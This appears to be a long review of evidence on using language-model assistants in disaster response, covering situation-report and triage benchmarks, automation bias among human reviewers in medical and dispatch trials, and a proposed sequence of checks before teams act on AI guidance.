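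These faults varied in seriousness. Some citations were merely unnecessary, and some claims were reasonable inferences that no source stated outright. The researchers classed 3.0% of citations as hallucinations. Some irrelevant answers were failed abstentions, which began with a warning such as "The sources do not provide clear answers to that" and then speculated anyway. A later summary could easily include the speculation without the warning. Five experts compared the system with two others and gave none of the three particularly strong ratings for reliability.

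Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers would like an AI model to do it. Decostanzi and colleagues had a model rate the relevance of answers, and it agreed with the human annotators 70.1% of the time. It accepted 97.1% of the answers that people had accepted, but people had rejected about 30% of the answers it accepted. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 81.0%, and the researchers describe this as good alignment.

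That description is too generous. The published figures imply that people rejected about a third of the answers and that the AI judge also rejected only about one in five of those. A judge that approved every answer would have had an F1 score of 79%. The implied acceptance rate of about 66% also does not fit the 86.3% reported for relevance, so the two results cannot rest on the same set of judgments. Whatever explains the mismatch, an agency should not rely on this kind of judge to remove bad answers.

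In a later study of newer models, *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had two DeepSeek V4 models write situation reports from social media posts about five disasters. AI judges then checked 261 drafts and 121 professional reports for 15 types of information, such as casualties, displacement and access. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one judge gave the best set of drafts 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference too small to be meaningful. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher.

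The drafts did much worse when Kumar compared their numbers with those in official reports from the same day. In the three disasters with the most data, the drafts contained only 5% to 11% of the official figures, so a draft can have a paragraph under every heading and still lack most of them. Most of the numbers in the drafts came from the posts. Software found 85% to 90% of them there, and a manual check of 25 matches confirmed 24. Most of the official figures were absent from the posts. A manual check of 50 figures that the software had marked as absent confirmed 45.

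Common automatic scores did not detect this. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, tended to be lower for drafts that covered more of the 15 types of information. The drafts also omitted their date and issuing organisation more often than professional reports did. A coordinator needs both to decide whether to trust a figure.

### Urgent advice and triage

Advice on what to do in the first minutes is harder to score, because several answers may be reasonable. In *RESPONSE*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of disasters and asked them to identify the main problem and a missing resource, and to suggest what to do immediately, after a week and after a month. In one case, a wildfire was burning beside a highway and the missing resource was clean air. The resulting question was how to protect people from the smoke, and the human answer was to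 close the roads into the area and mobilise firefighters.

The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 such questions and limited each answer to 15 words. Fifty evaluators then compared GPT-4's answers and explanations with the human ones, using 100 questions for each time frame. For immediate action, they preferred to follow GPT-4's advice in 37.3% of cases and the human advice in 56.8%; the rest were ties. For action after a week or a month, they preferred GPT-4's advice about 58% of the time.

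The 37% is a preference rate, although the paper's abstract calls it "human-evaluated correctness", so it does not mean that 63% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. The gap still appears real, because when evaluators compared two human answers, about 70% had no clear preference.

The quality of the human answers is less clear. Ordinary people wrote them, although environmental engineers checked a sample. When a flood disrupted transport, the human answer was to announce the flooding. GPT-4's answer was to seek higher ground, and Claude's was to check the roads and find alternative routes. A transport officer would probably choose Claude's answer, but the evaluators judged only GPT-4's. The test also concerns missing resources such as clean air, so it does not show whether a model detects a missing report.

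Triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, has clearer right answers. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 391 simulated patients in September 2023. The model had to sort them with START, a simple flowchart that assigns one of four colours according to breathing, circulation and consciousness. GPT-4 was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 73% for people in an earlier review. It rated 32.9% of cases as too urgent, which in a real disaster would take staff away from the patients who need them first. When the researchers repeated the same request ten times, GPT-4 gave the same colour every time in only 49% of cases. The result is a useful historical baseline, but it is no guide to current models because GPT-4 is more than three years old.

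Later work shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead, because accuracy can vary with the mix of cases. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 artificial START cases and tested six models, including Claude Opus 4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate when the four triage colours were equally common than when the cases followed the mix in an earlier test. A model's accuracy could therefore differ between a bus crash with mostly minor injuries and an earthquake with many people trapped.

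A model's performance also depends on the information it receives about each patient. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated cases from the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Adding a conversation with the patient reduced by 79.7% the number of cases whose urgency the model underestimated. The conversations were artificial, though, and a real patient in a noisy crowd may give a much less useful account.

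*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how even newer models answered patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of urgency in 77.3% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four of 50 high-risk cases. These scores come from a different task with different categories, so the difference between 63.9% and 77.3% does not measure progress in disaster triage.

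### What the tests leave out

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since DisastQA appeared in January 2026 and DisasterBench in May. Newer models may well do better at planning, where the best model left more than a quarter of the tasks unsolved. On DisastQA's multiple-choice questions, the top score was already 99.7% when models were given the correct passage, so that part of the test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Both benchmarks are entirely in English, so they are a poor guide for teams that receive field messages in Hausa or Bengali.

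In all of these tests, the situation stays the same while the model works. The passages it reads remain correct, and the triage patients' conditions do not change. Hagiwara and colleagues list this as a limit of their own cases. In a flood, an assistant might give a correct route at nine o'clock and need to withdraw it at ten because a bridge has collapsed. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators would have to send it new and sometimes contradictory reports while it worked, then check whether it corrected what it had already told people.

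The tests also leave out other agencies. In DisasterBench, every tool is available and no agency owns any of them. In a real operation, a hospital and a fire department may both want the only truck that can drive through deep water. A coordinator has to find out which of them can wait, what each would accept instead and whether earlier promises still hold. A model could plan the truck's use flawlessly without producing a plan that both agencies would follow.

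None of these studies measured whether an assistant helped a response team make better decisions. Kumar states that the situation-report study involved no practitioners and no deployment. Diallo and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the advice, but those people were not managing a disaster. Better evidence would come from giving similar teams the same exercise, some with the assistant and some without, and comparing where they sent the trucks and how long they took. Benchmarks can help an agency reject a weak model, but the agency still has to test the assistant with its own documents and staff.

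## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers catch some of an assistant's errors but miss many others, including errors they know enough to spot. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which medical researchers gave doctors a mix of right and wrong advice from a language model and recorded what the doctors did with it. There seem to be no comparable trials yet with emergency managers or humanitarian analysts.

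The medical results partly apply to disaster response, because doctors checking a model's diagnosis and planning officers checking a model's summary are both trained people reviewing fluent text, often in a hurry. But the written cases in the medical trials contain the facts that expose the error. A planning officer at a desk may have no information showing that a bridge is gone, so the medical catch rates probably overstate how often officers would catch errors about conditions on the ground.

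### Trusting the tool too much or too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. A logistics chief makes an error of commission by sending a truck because the assistant lists the road as open, despite having heard that the bridge is down. A coordinator makes an error of omission by working down the assistant's ranking without asking about the district with no phone mast. Omissions are probably harder to catch because there is no statement on the screen to disagree with.

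Psychologists explain both errors largely by attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in which people skipped their own checks most often when they had a lot on their minds. A duty officer with three phones ringing has good reason to focus on other work if the assistant seems to be handling the summary.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, often after too many false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the assistant useless, so a fair test has to count both the bad advice accepted and the good advice rejected.

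### When the advice is wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, an influential early study published in Nature, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to judge whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could tell were hard. They did well on easy sums and many anagrams, which take seconds to check. Most participants were not experts, and the newest model was GPT-4, so the study doesn't show whether professionals would do better with later tools.

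Professionals also follow wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. The course evidently didn't prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the course helped.

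In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then look at an assistant's answer with its sources, and then keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But in the 48 cases where the physician started out right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times, giving it up in about a third of these cases.

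Groups are not necessarily safer than individual reviewers. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small trial in which some teams of students used a language model during simulated trauma cases. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the teams without it varied but generally did better. The teams with the model also talked less and often deferred to it. Although the participants were students and their prompts were poor, the reduced discussion should still concern operations centres, where a colleague who remembers that a bridge is down may be the best check available.

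Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying.

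That trial did not plant errors, however, so it provides little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught any. The physicians in Pakistan and in the dermatology study were experts judging problems from their own field. Expertise and a real stake in the outcome probably reduce automation bias but do not remove it.

### When people ignore good advice

The best evidence from emergency work concerns people who trusted a tool too little. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service between September 2018 and December 2019 and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for only a random half of the flagged calls. Of the 654 eligible cardiac arrests, they recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a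 difference that could easily be due to chance.

The software flagged all 318 cardiac arrests in the group that saw alerts, about 20 seconds faster than the dispatchers, yet the dispatchers failed to recognise 22 of them. They were probably cautious because about 82% of the alerts were false, more than four for every real arrest, although the trial did not establish why they ignored alerts. Acting on every alert would have meant sending 2.7% more ambulances. That may have been worthwhile, but each dispatcher saw one doubtful alert at a time and not the total.

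Dispatch research has progressed slowly since then. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and one from Sweden. In the Swedish trial, when ambulances were short, dispatchers with a computer-generated risk score chose the right patient to prioritise 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without the score. Lee, Kim and Chang judged that trial to be at high risk of bias. Two of the 18 studies relied mainly on a large language model. One compared the model's priorities with those of paramedics and the other simulated emergency calls, so neither shows whether a dispatcher would notice the model's mistakes.

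Doctors also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Later trials have found larger gains for assisted doctors, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), they still do not reliably beat the model alone. These results don't show that an agency would do better without reviewers, because the model had every relevant fact about those patients, which is rarely the case in a flood.

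### What makes checking harder

Time pressure can make reviewers miss more errors, at least when it is extreme. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with a wrong AI prediction 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, however, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments with or without a time limit, though the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. That 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many with sound advice, so it doesn't mean that the pathologists caught 93% of the errors.

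The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they already liked AI. A copilot that lets reviewers accept a draft with one click creates the same imbalance in effort, because fixing the draft can take several minutes.

Fatigue may plausibly make reviewers miss errors too, but there is less evidence for it. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath, a site for clinical trials, lists tiredness on long shifts among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the researchers did not compare rested physicians with tired ones. An agency planning for the third night of a flood therefore has to rely on common sense to judge how fatigue will affect its reviewers.

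Fluent wording probably makes people less careful when they check a model's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these answers are often convincing even when they are wrong, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no study that had directly tested the effect on people's checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes what careless checking looked like in a study that planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers to 77 people. Those who relied too much on the model tended to skip reading the task properly and to paste in whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway.

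Reviewers may find it hardest to catch errors from a tool that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment had no group whose tool made mistakes from the start, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the ten correct suggestions at the beginning.

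### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An assistant gives a team 200 answers in a week, and 20 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each check all 200. The first catches 80% of the wrong answers and the second catches 40%. Each also rejects nine (5%) of the 180 correct answers.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers let through | 4 | 12 |
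| Correct answers rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 4 of 175 (2.3%) | 12 of 183 (6.6%) |

Without review, 10% of the answers would be wrong, so even the weaker reviewer does some good. But a manager could not easily tell the two reviewers apart, because both appear to be doing the job. The first rejects 25 answers and the second rejects 17. More than half of the answers the second reviewer rejects are correct.

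Now suppose the agency buys a better assistant that makes half as many errors, getting only ten of the 200 answers wrong. If the first reviewer comes to trust it and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, six wrong answers get into the agency's plans instead of four. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far vigilance falls, and the mammogram experiment suggests it can fall steeply.

The dermatology physicians resisted 65% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. At that rate, seven of the original 20 errors would get through, and the true figure would probably be higher, because a reviewer does not always know the right answer beforehand. The calculation also leaves out omissions. If nobody asks about a district and the assistant never mentions it, neither reviewer has an answer to reject.

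### What disaster research has measured

There is very little data on how often human reviewers catch AI errors in disaster response. Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies of people working with AI in disasters and sorted them into four groups: decision support, the coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. The studies cover drones that detect screams, software that sorts tweets into requests and offers, virtual-reality training for volunteers, and a language model that drafts response plans.

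The review's rules excluded purely theoretical work, but several of the studies it describes are mainly conceptual. Most of the figures it reports concern software. For example, one model chose temporary housing with 85% accuracy, and another detected wildfires with 99% accuracy. A few figures concern people, including those from Rastogi's time-limit experiment and from a study of an augmented-reality system that cut the time for search-and-rescue tasks by 15%.

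Domfeh and Dancy do not count how many of the 51 studies measured people's decisions. Going by their descriptions, a small minority did, and none of the descriptions reports a comparison of responders' decisions with and without AI during an actual disaster. The review is therefore useful for learning what engineers have built, but it offers almost no evidence on whether a tired planning officer will notice a wrong road report.

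### Showing confidence

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers how far to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier Pakistani trial, three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

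This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies. The rating was the average from three models of different families. It did not rely on ChatGPT's stated confidence, and models' stated confidence was a poor guide in the disaster-image tests. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

A traffic light would probably help an emergency team less. The three models could detect a planted medical error because their training covered medicine. If all three are given Monday's report that the road is open, their answers will most likely agree and the light will be green, even if the road has since closed.

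### Showing sources and reasons

In the dermatology study, the assistant's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question judged that at least one linked source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The same links made the wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians whose first answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the assistant's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it in the source. Every physician saw sources, so the study doesn't compare showing sources with hiding them. The pattern still fits the flood example, because the officer who opens Monday's report will find that it does support the claim that the road is open.

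Explanations have a mixed record as well. According to *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI advice lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points, and explaining the advice with marked-up images did not significantly protect them. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A link that opens at the right sentence, with its date, makes checking easier than a link to a 60-page report.

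The format of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis or as a ranked list of five. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top item on the list 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the other two formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the list made no clear difference. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so format may not explain all of the difference in results.

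Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five possibilities makes people less likely to think of a sixth. A ranking of districts by need could similarly make reviewers less likely to notice that a district is missing because it never reported. Step-by-step reasoning might help if it lists the reports behind the ranking, though participants in the experiment weren't looking for missing reports.

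### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the assistant's. A planning officer, for example, would write down which road to use before opening the assistant's plan. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching faces, describes the evidence for it as preliminary.

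In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians work on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The largest difference was on the final diagnosis and next steps, where those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the model was very good at these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so following its advice was usually the right choice. The trial shows that when the tool is right, deciding first makes little difference to overall accuracy and adds perhaps a minute to a ten-minute case, but it does not show what happens when the tool is wrong.

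In the trial, physicians who decided first then pasted their answers into the assistant, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the assistant's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the assistant went first. The assistant was partly repeating the physicians' own opinions, so a reviewer who decides first should record the decision somewhere the assistant cannot read it.

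Deciding before seeing the assistant's answer does not guarantee that reviewers will catch its errors. The dermatology physicians all recorded their own answers first, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the assistant contradicted.

### Planting known errors

An agency can also plant a few errors in the answers its reviewers check and count how many they find. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. The trials in Pakistan planted errors to measure how physicians behave, and they show that the method works for measurement. They did not test whether it also keeps reviewers alert. It might, since a reviewer who expects mistakes has a reason to keep looking.

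Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes more planted errors than a manager might expect. If a reviewer catches four of ten, the best estimate of the catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If the reviewer catches 20 of 50, the range narrows to between 26% and 55%. A small team would need weeks to test 50 errors during live work, or would have to run the test as an exercise. An exercise is also safer, because a planted error that the reviewer misses during a live response could send a truck to the wrong place.

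The planted errors should also resemble the ones that matter. One useful test is to delete a district from the ranking and see whether anyone asks why it is missing.

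## What should a reviewer check before a team acts on AI guidance?

Before a team acts on AI guidance, a reviewer should check whether it breaks a rule, where its facts came from and how old they are, which places or groups it leaves out, and whether people at the location agree with it. The quick checks come first, so that a crew isn't sent to inspect a route when a clerk can already see that the plan won't work. A person with authority then decides whether to act and records why.

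The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide from May 2026, advises agencies to decide, before they deploy a tool, where human review must happen, so that nobody assumes someone else is checking. It offers no evidence that this advice works, and there seem to be no trials of a full review sequence in a disaster response. The evidence for the individual checks comes from weather alerts, simulated drone rescues and cybersecurity. The sequence below is therefore a sensible but unproven proposal.

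| Check | Who could do it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Software, using the agency's rules | Missing approvals, expired reports, totals that don't add up | False statements that break no rule |
| Sources and dates | Planning or information officer | Invented figures, lost caveats, old reports | Recent reports that are wrong |
| Missing places and groups | Liaison officer or local staff | Silent districts, unregistered people | People who are on no list at all |
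| Field check | Crew, volunteer or partner at the location | Changes that nobody has recorded | Anything out of the observer's sight, and later changes |
| Decision | Incident commander or responsible official | Poor trade-offs, clashes with other operations | Errors that no earlier check found |
| Record of the reason | Clerk or the decision-maker | Patterns of error, afterwards | The error in front of the team |

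### Automatic checks

Software is good at checking anything an agency can write down as a rule. It can pause a plan that relies on an old road report, assigns 250 people to a shelter with 200 places, or calls for moving residents without the commander's approval.

Cybersecurity teams face a similar problem when AI drafts their response to an attack. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models plan responses to 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. The models chose from five actions, such as disconnecting a computer or restoring it to service. A rule checker then reviewed each plan before any analyst would see it. It could add a compulsory step, insert a step that had to come earlier, or remove an action that lacked the required approval. For example, if a plan restored a computer before anyone had saved the evidence on it, the checker would insert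 a step to save it first.

The checker removed 466 unapproved actions from 800 plans, and no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident. Only the approval rules led to changes, so the main results don't show how well the checker adds missing steps or corrects the order of steps.

Including the rules in the prompt did not reliably stop models from breaking them, so a reviewer still needs to check the plan. With the policy text included, the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 36% to 87%. The researchers did not establish why.

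An emergency team would need to change this design so that the checker keeps unapproved actions and marks them for human approval, a setting Barbieri and colleagues also describe. Otherwise, if nobody has yet approved an evacuation during a flood, the checker would delete the most urgent line in the plan. Approval rules also don't catch a plan that leaves out a necessary evacuation. For that, the agency needs a rule that requires an action, such as "if the river passes four metres, the plan must cover the east bank".

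Another automatic check compares several answers from the same model. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, had a model propose three possible next actions after a cyberattack and predict how much longer recovery would take after each. Their system turns the spread of the three predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1:

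consistency = exp(−0.3 × sum of squared differences from the average)

If all three predictions are five steps, the score is 1. If they are five, five and six, the average is 5.33, the squared differences from it add up to 0.67, and the score is about 0.82. The system abstains when the score is 0.9 or lower, so even this small disagreement makes it abstain. The model then tries again using feedback from an expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network.

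Across 25 incidents, 2% of the system's actions were hallucinated, meaning they brought recovery no closer. The rate was 6% with abstention switched off. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. An emergency team could similarly ask an AI assistant for a route three times and phone someone if the travel times differ widely. But as with the traffic lights for physicians, agreement is weak evidence that the route is right if every answer relies on the same outdated report.

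Automatic checks are much weaker at judging what ordinary sentences imply. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a Claude-based assistant on 69 cases built from real US National Weather Service alerts. In versions of the test where the assistant could not see the alert, it often described calm conditions or no immediate threat while the alert was in force. Fadurudeen found 57 such answers by reading every answer. A program that searched for telltale phrases found four of the 57, and 17 of the 21 answers it flagged were fine. None of the misleading answers stated outright that there was no alert, which is probably why the program missed most of them.

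### Sources and dates

The reviewer next opens the sources for the claims that the action depends on. If the action is sending a water truck, those claims are about the location, the need and the route. Checking the rest of the guidance would take time away from these three.

The reviewer should check when someone saw the road, rather than when a clerk uploaded the report. The reviewer should also check the original report for qualifiers the assistant dropped, such as "about" or "so far", and see whether a later report has replaced the original.

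Sometimes the assistant has no current source, and it may not disclose this. In Fadurudeen's test, the assistant gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases when it could not see the alerts. When the prompt told it to disclose this, it did so in only 12 cases and gave false reassurance in 31. The rise from 26 to 31 could be due to chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. With the alerts connected, the assistant gave no false reassurance. A reviewer should therefore check whether the feed is working and when it last updated, instead of relying on the assistant to mention a gap.

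Even a live official source can be misleading. An early version of Fadurudeen's data included ten tsunami warnings, all of which were nationwide tests. The assistant's software did not filter out test messages, so it could have presented one to a user as real. Fadurudeen noticed the problem only by reading an answer in which the model had identified a warning as a test. A simple automatic rule can reject any alert whose status is not "Actual".

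These results come from one model and five days of alerts. Fadurudeen also built the assistant, labelled every answer alone and settled the final categories after a first round of labelling, so the perfect score with alerts connected may be too high.

### Missing places and groups

The reviewer needs a list from another source, such as a census map or a register of care homes, to find districts that the assistant never mentioned. The reviewer then labels each place on the list "need reported", "checked and no need found", or "no report".

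A reviewer can ask the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's question, "Does this output reflect genuine need or a gap in our data?" It also applies to groups within a place. A district may have sent hundreds of messages without any from people who have no phone, cannot read the form or avoid registering because they fear the authorities.

Official lists also have gaps. An informal settlement may be missing from both the assistant's data and the census map, so the reviewer should also ask local staff who else lives in the area. This check comes before the field check because it shows where the field team most needs to look.

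### The field check

A field check need not be a visit. A radio call to a fire crew near the road may take two minutes.

The caller should ask an open question, such as "What can you see at the underpass?", because a busy crew may just agree with a leading one, such as "River Road is open, isn't it?" The caller should also ask when the person last saw the place and how much of it they could see, since a driver at one end of a road may know nothing about the other end.

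Affected people can check guidance too. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends giving them a way to report errors and contest decisions made about them. This is useful for a food parcel list, which the agency can correct the following week. It is too slow for an evacuation, unless the bus crew asks people at their doors whether the guidance is right.

### The decision and the record

The decision-maker needs the proposed order, what the checks found and what remains unknown. "Road clear at 4.20 pm, no word from the care home" is more useful than the label "verified". The decision-maker also has to make choices that no source can settle, such as whether to use the only high-water truck for 20 people now or 60 people later.

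The Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends naming one person who is accountable for each decision and making it easy to override the AI. If reviewers could choose a reason from a short menu ("source too old", "place missing", "field report disagrees"), rejecting a draft would be nearly as quick as accepting it with one click.

The guide also recommends recording every override. An agency should record acceptances as well, because a log of overrides contains only the errors that somebody caught. Each entry needs the assistant's original text, the final order, the reason for the decision, the name of the person who made it, and the time when someone should review it. The review time helps the next shift, who otherwise take over a route without knowing how long ago anyone drove it.

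### Matching the review to the possible harm

Running every check on every output would use up the time the assistant is supposed to save. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy suggests checking more carefully when an output concerns affected people, when the situation is changing quickly, when a finding is surprising or suspiciously neat, or when a major decision depends on it. These are reasonable warning signs, but nearly every output in a disaster shows at least one of them, so they don't help a duty officer decide which of 40 outputs to check first.

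It also helps to ask how much harm the guidance could do and whether the team could undo it. The table gives one possible scale, which an agency could adapt to the risk levels in its own policy.

| Guidance | If it is wrong | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Draft meeting note | A colleague corrects it later | The author reads it through |
| Situation report | Readers may act before a correction arrives | Sources, dates and missing places |
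| Order for a water truck | The team loses hours, but the truck can turn round | The same, plus a call to the destination and the logistics chief's approval |
| Public warning | A correction may not reach everyone | Every check, plus a second person |
| Evacuation order | People may die on the road or at home | Every check, a second person and the official with legal authority |

The scale has to cover advice to do nothing. Following advice not to evacuate can be just as irreversible as following advice to evacuate, but it creates no order for anyone to sign, so the advice can easily escape review. An agency can address this by requiring someone to sign the decision about an area at fixed times, whether or not the decision is to evacuate.

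A team can also separate the steps of a plan that it can undo from those it can't. Buses can drive to the pickup point and start loading while a crew inspects the road. If the road is closed, the passengers have lost some time but are still on dry ground.

### Who reviews, and when to add a second person

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy says the reviewer should have the knowledge to judge an output and the authority to act on it. It adds that a water and sanitation officer, a protection specialist and a data analyst will each notice different things. The main reason to divide the checks among several roles, though, is that people who can see local conditions, such as a rising river, rarely have the authority to order an evacuation.

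In an emergency operations centre, the planning officer can check sources and dates, a liaison officer can look for places left out, and a dispatcher can arrange the field check. In a humanitarian operation, those jobs might go to an information management officer, the specialist for the sector concerned and the nearest field office. The decision then goes to the incident commander or the head of the country office. In some areas only a mayor or governor can order an evacuation, so the team should know in advance whom to call.

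Review by a second person is worth the delay when the team cannot undo the action, or when the first reviewer wrote the request and may be hoping for a particular answer. The first reviewer should also escalate when the sources contradict the field check, or when the guidance depends on a language or specialism they don't know.

A second reviewer helps most by using different information from the first. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 16%. If they read the same outdated road report, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second review may add almost nothing. One of them should call the crew while the other reads the documents.

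### Propose and confirm

A screen that shows the actual plan can help reviewers. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system with such a screen for rescue drones, described in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. An operator describes the task by voice or marks it on an image, and a language model turns the request into a plan for several drones.

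The operator can then review a short summary of the plan, the model's reasoning and the code that the drones will run. The drones don't fly until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it, the reason becomes a constraint on the next plan. For example, an operator who has just received a weather alert might enter "Avoid the northwest quadrant", and the model has to plan around that area.

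Ten drone operators tested the system in a simulator. Three drones had to map a disaster zone, find survivors by their heat and maintain a radio link. Each operator tried four methods in ten randomly generated scenes, for a total of 400 trials.

| Method | Successful missions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
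| Full system without review | 62% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
| Full system with review | 94% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

Review added 76 seconds to the average mission and cut failures from 38 in 100 to 6. Half of those 38 failures happened when a drone flew into a wind zone, a hazard that appeared at random after the first minute. Part of the benefit therefore came from people being able to account for a hazard the first plan had left out, which an officer who reads the same outdated database as the assistant can't do.

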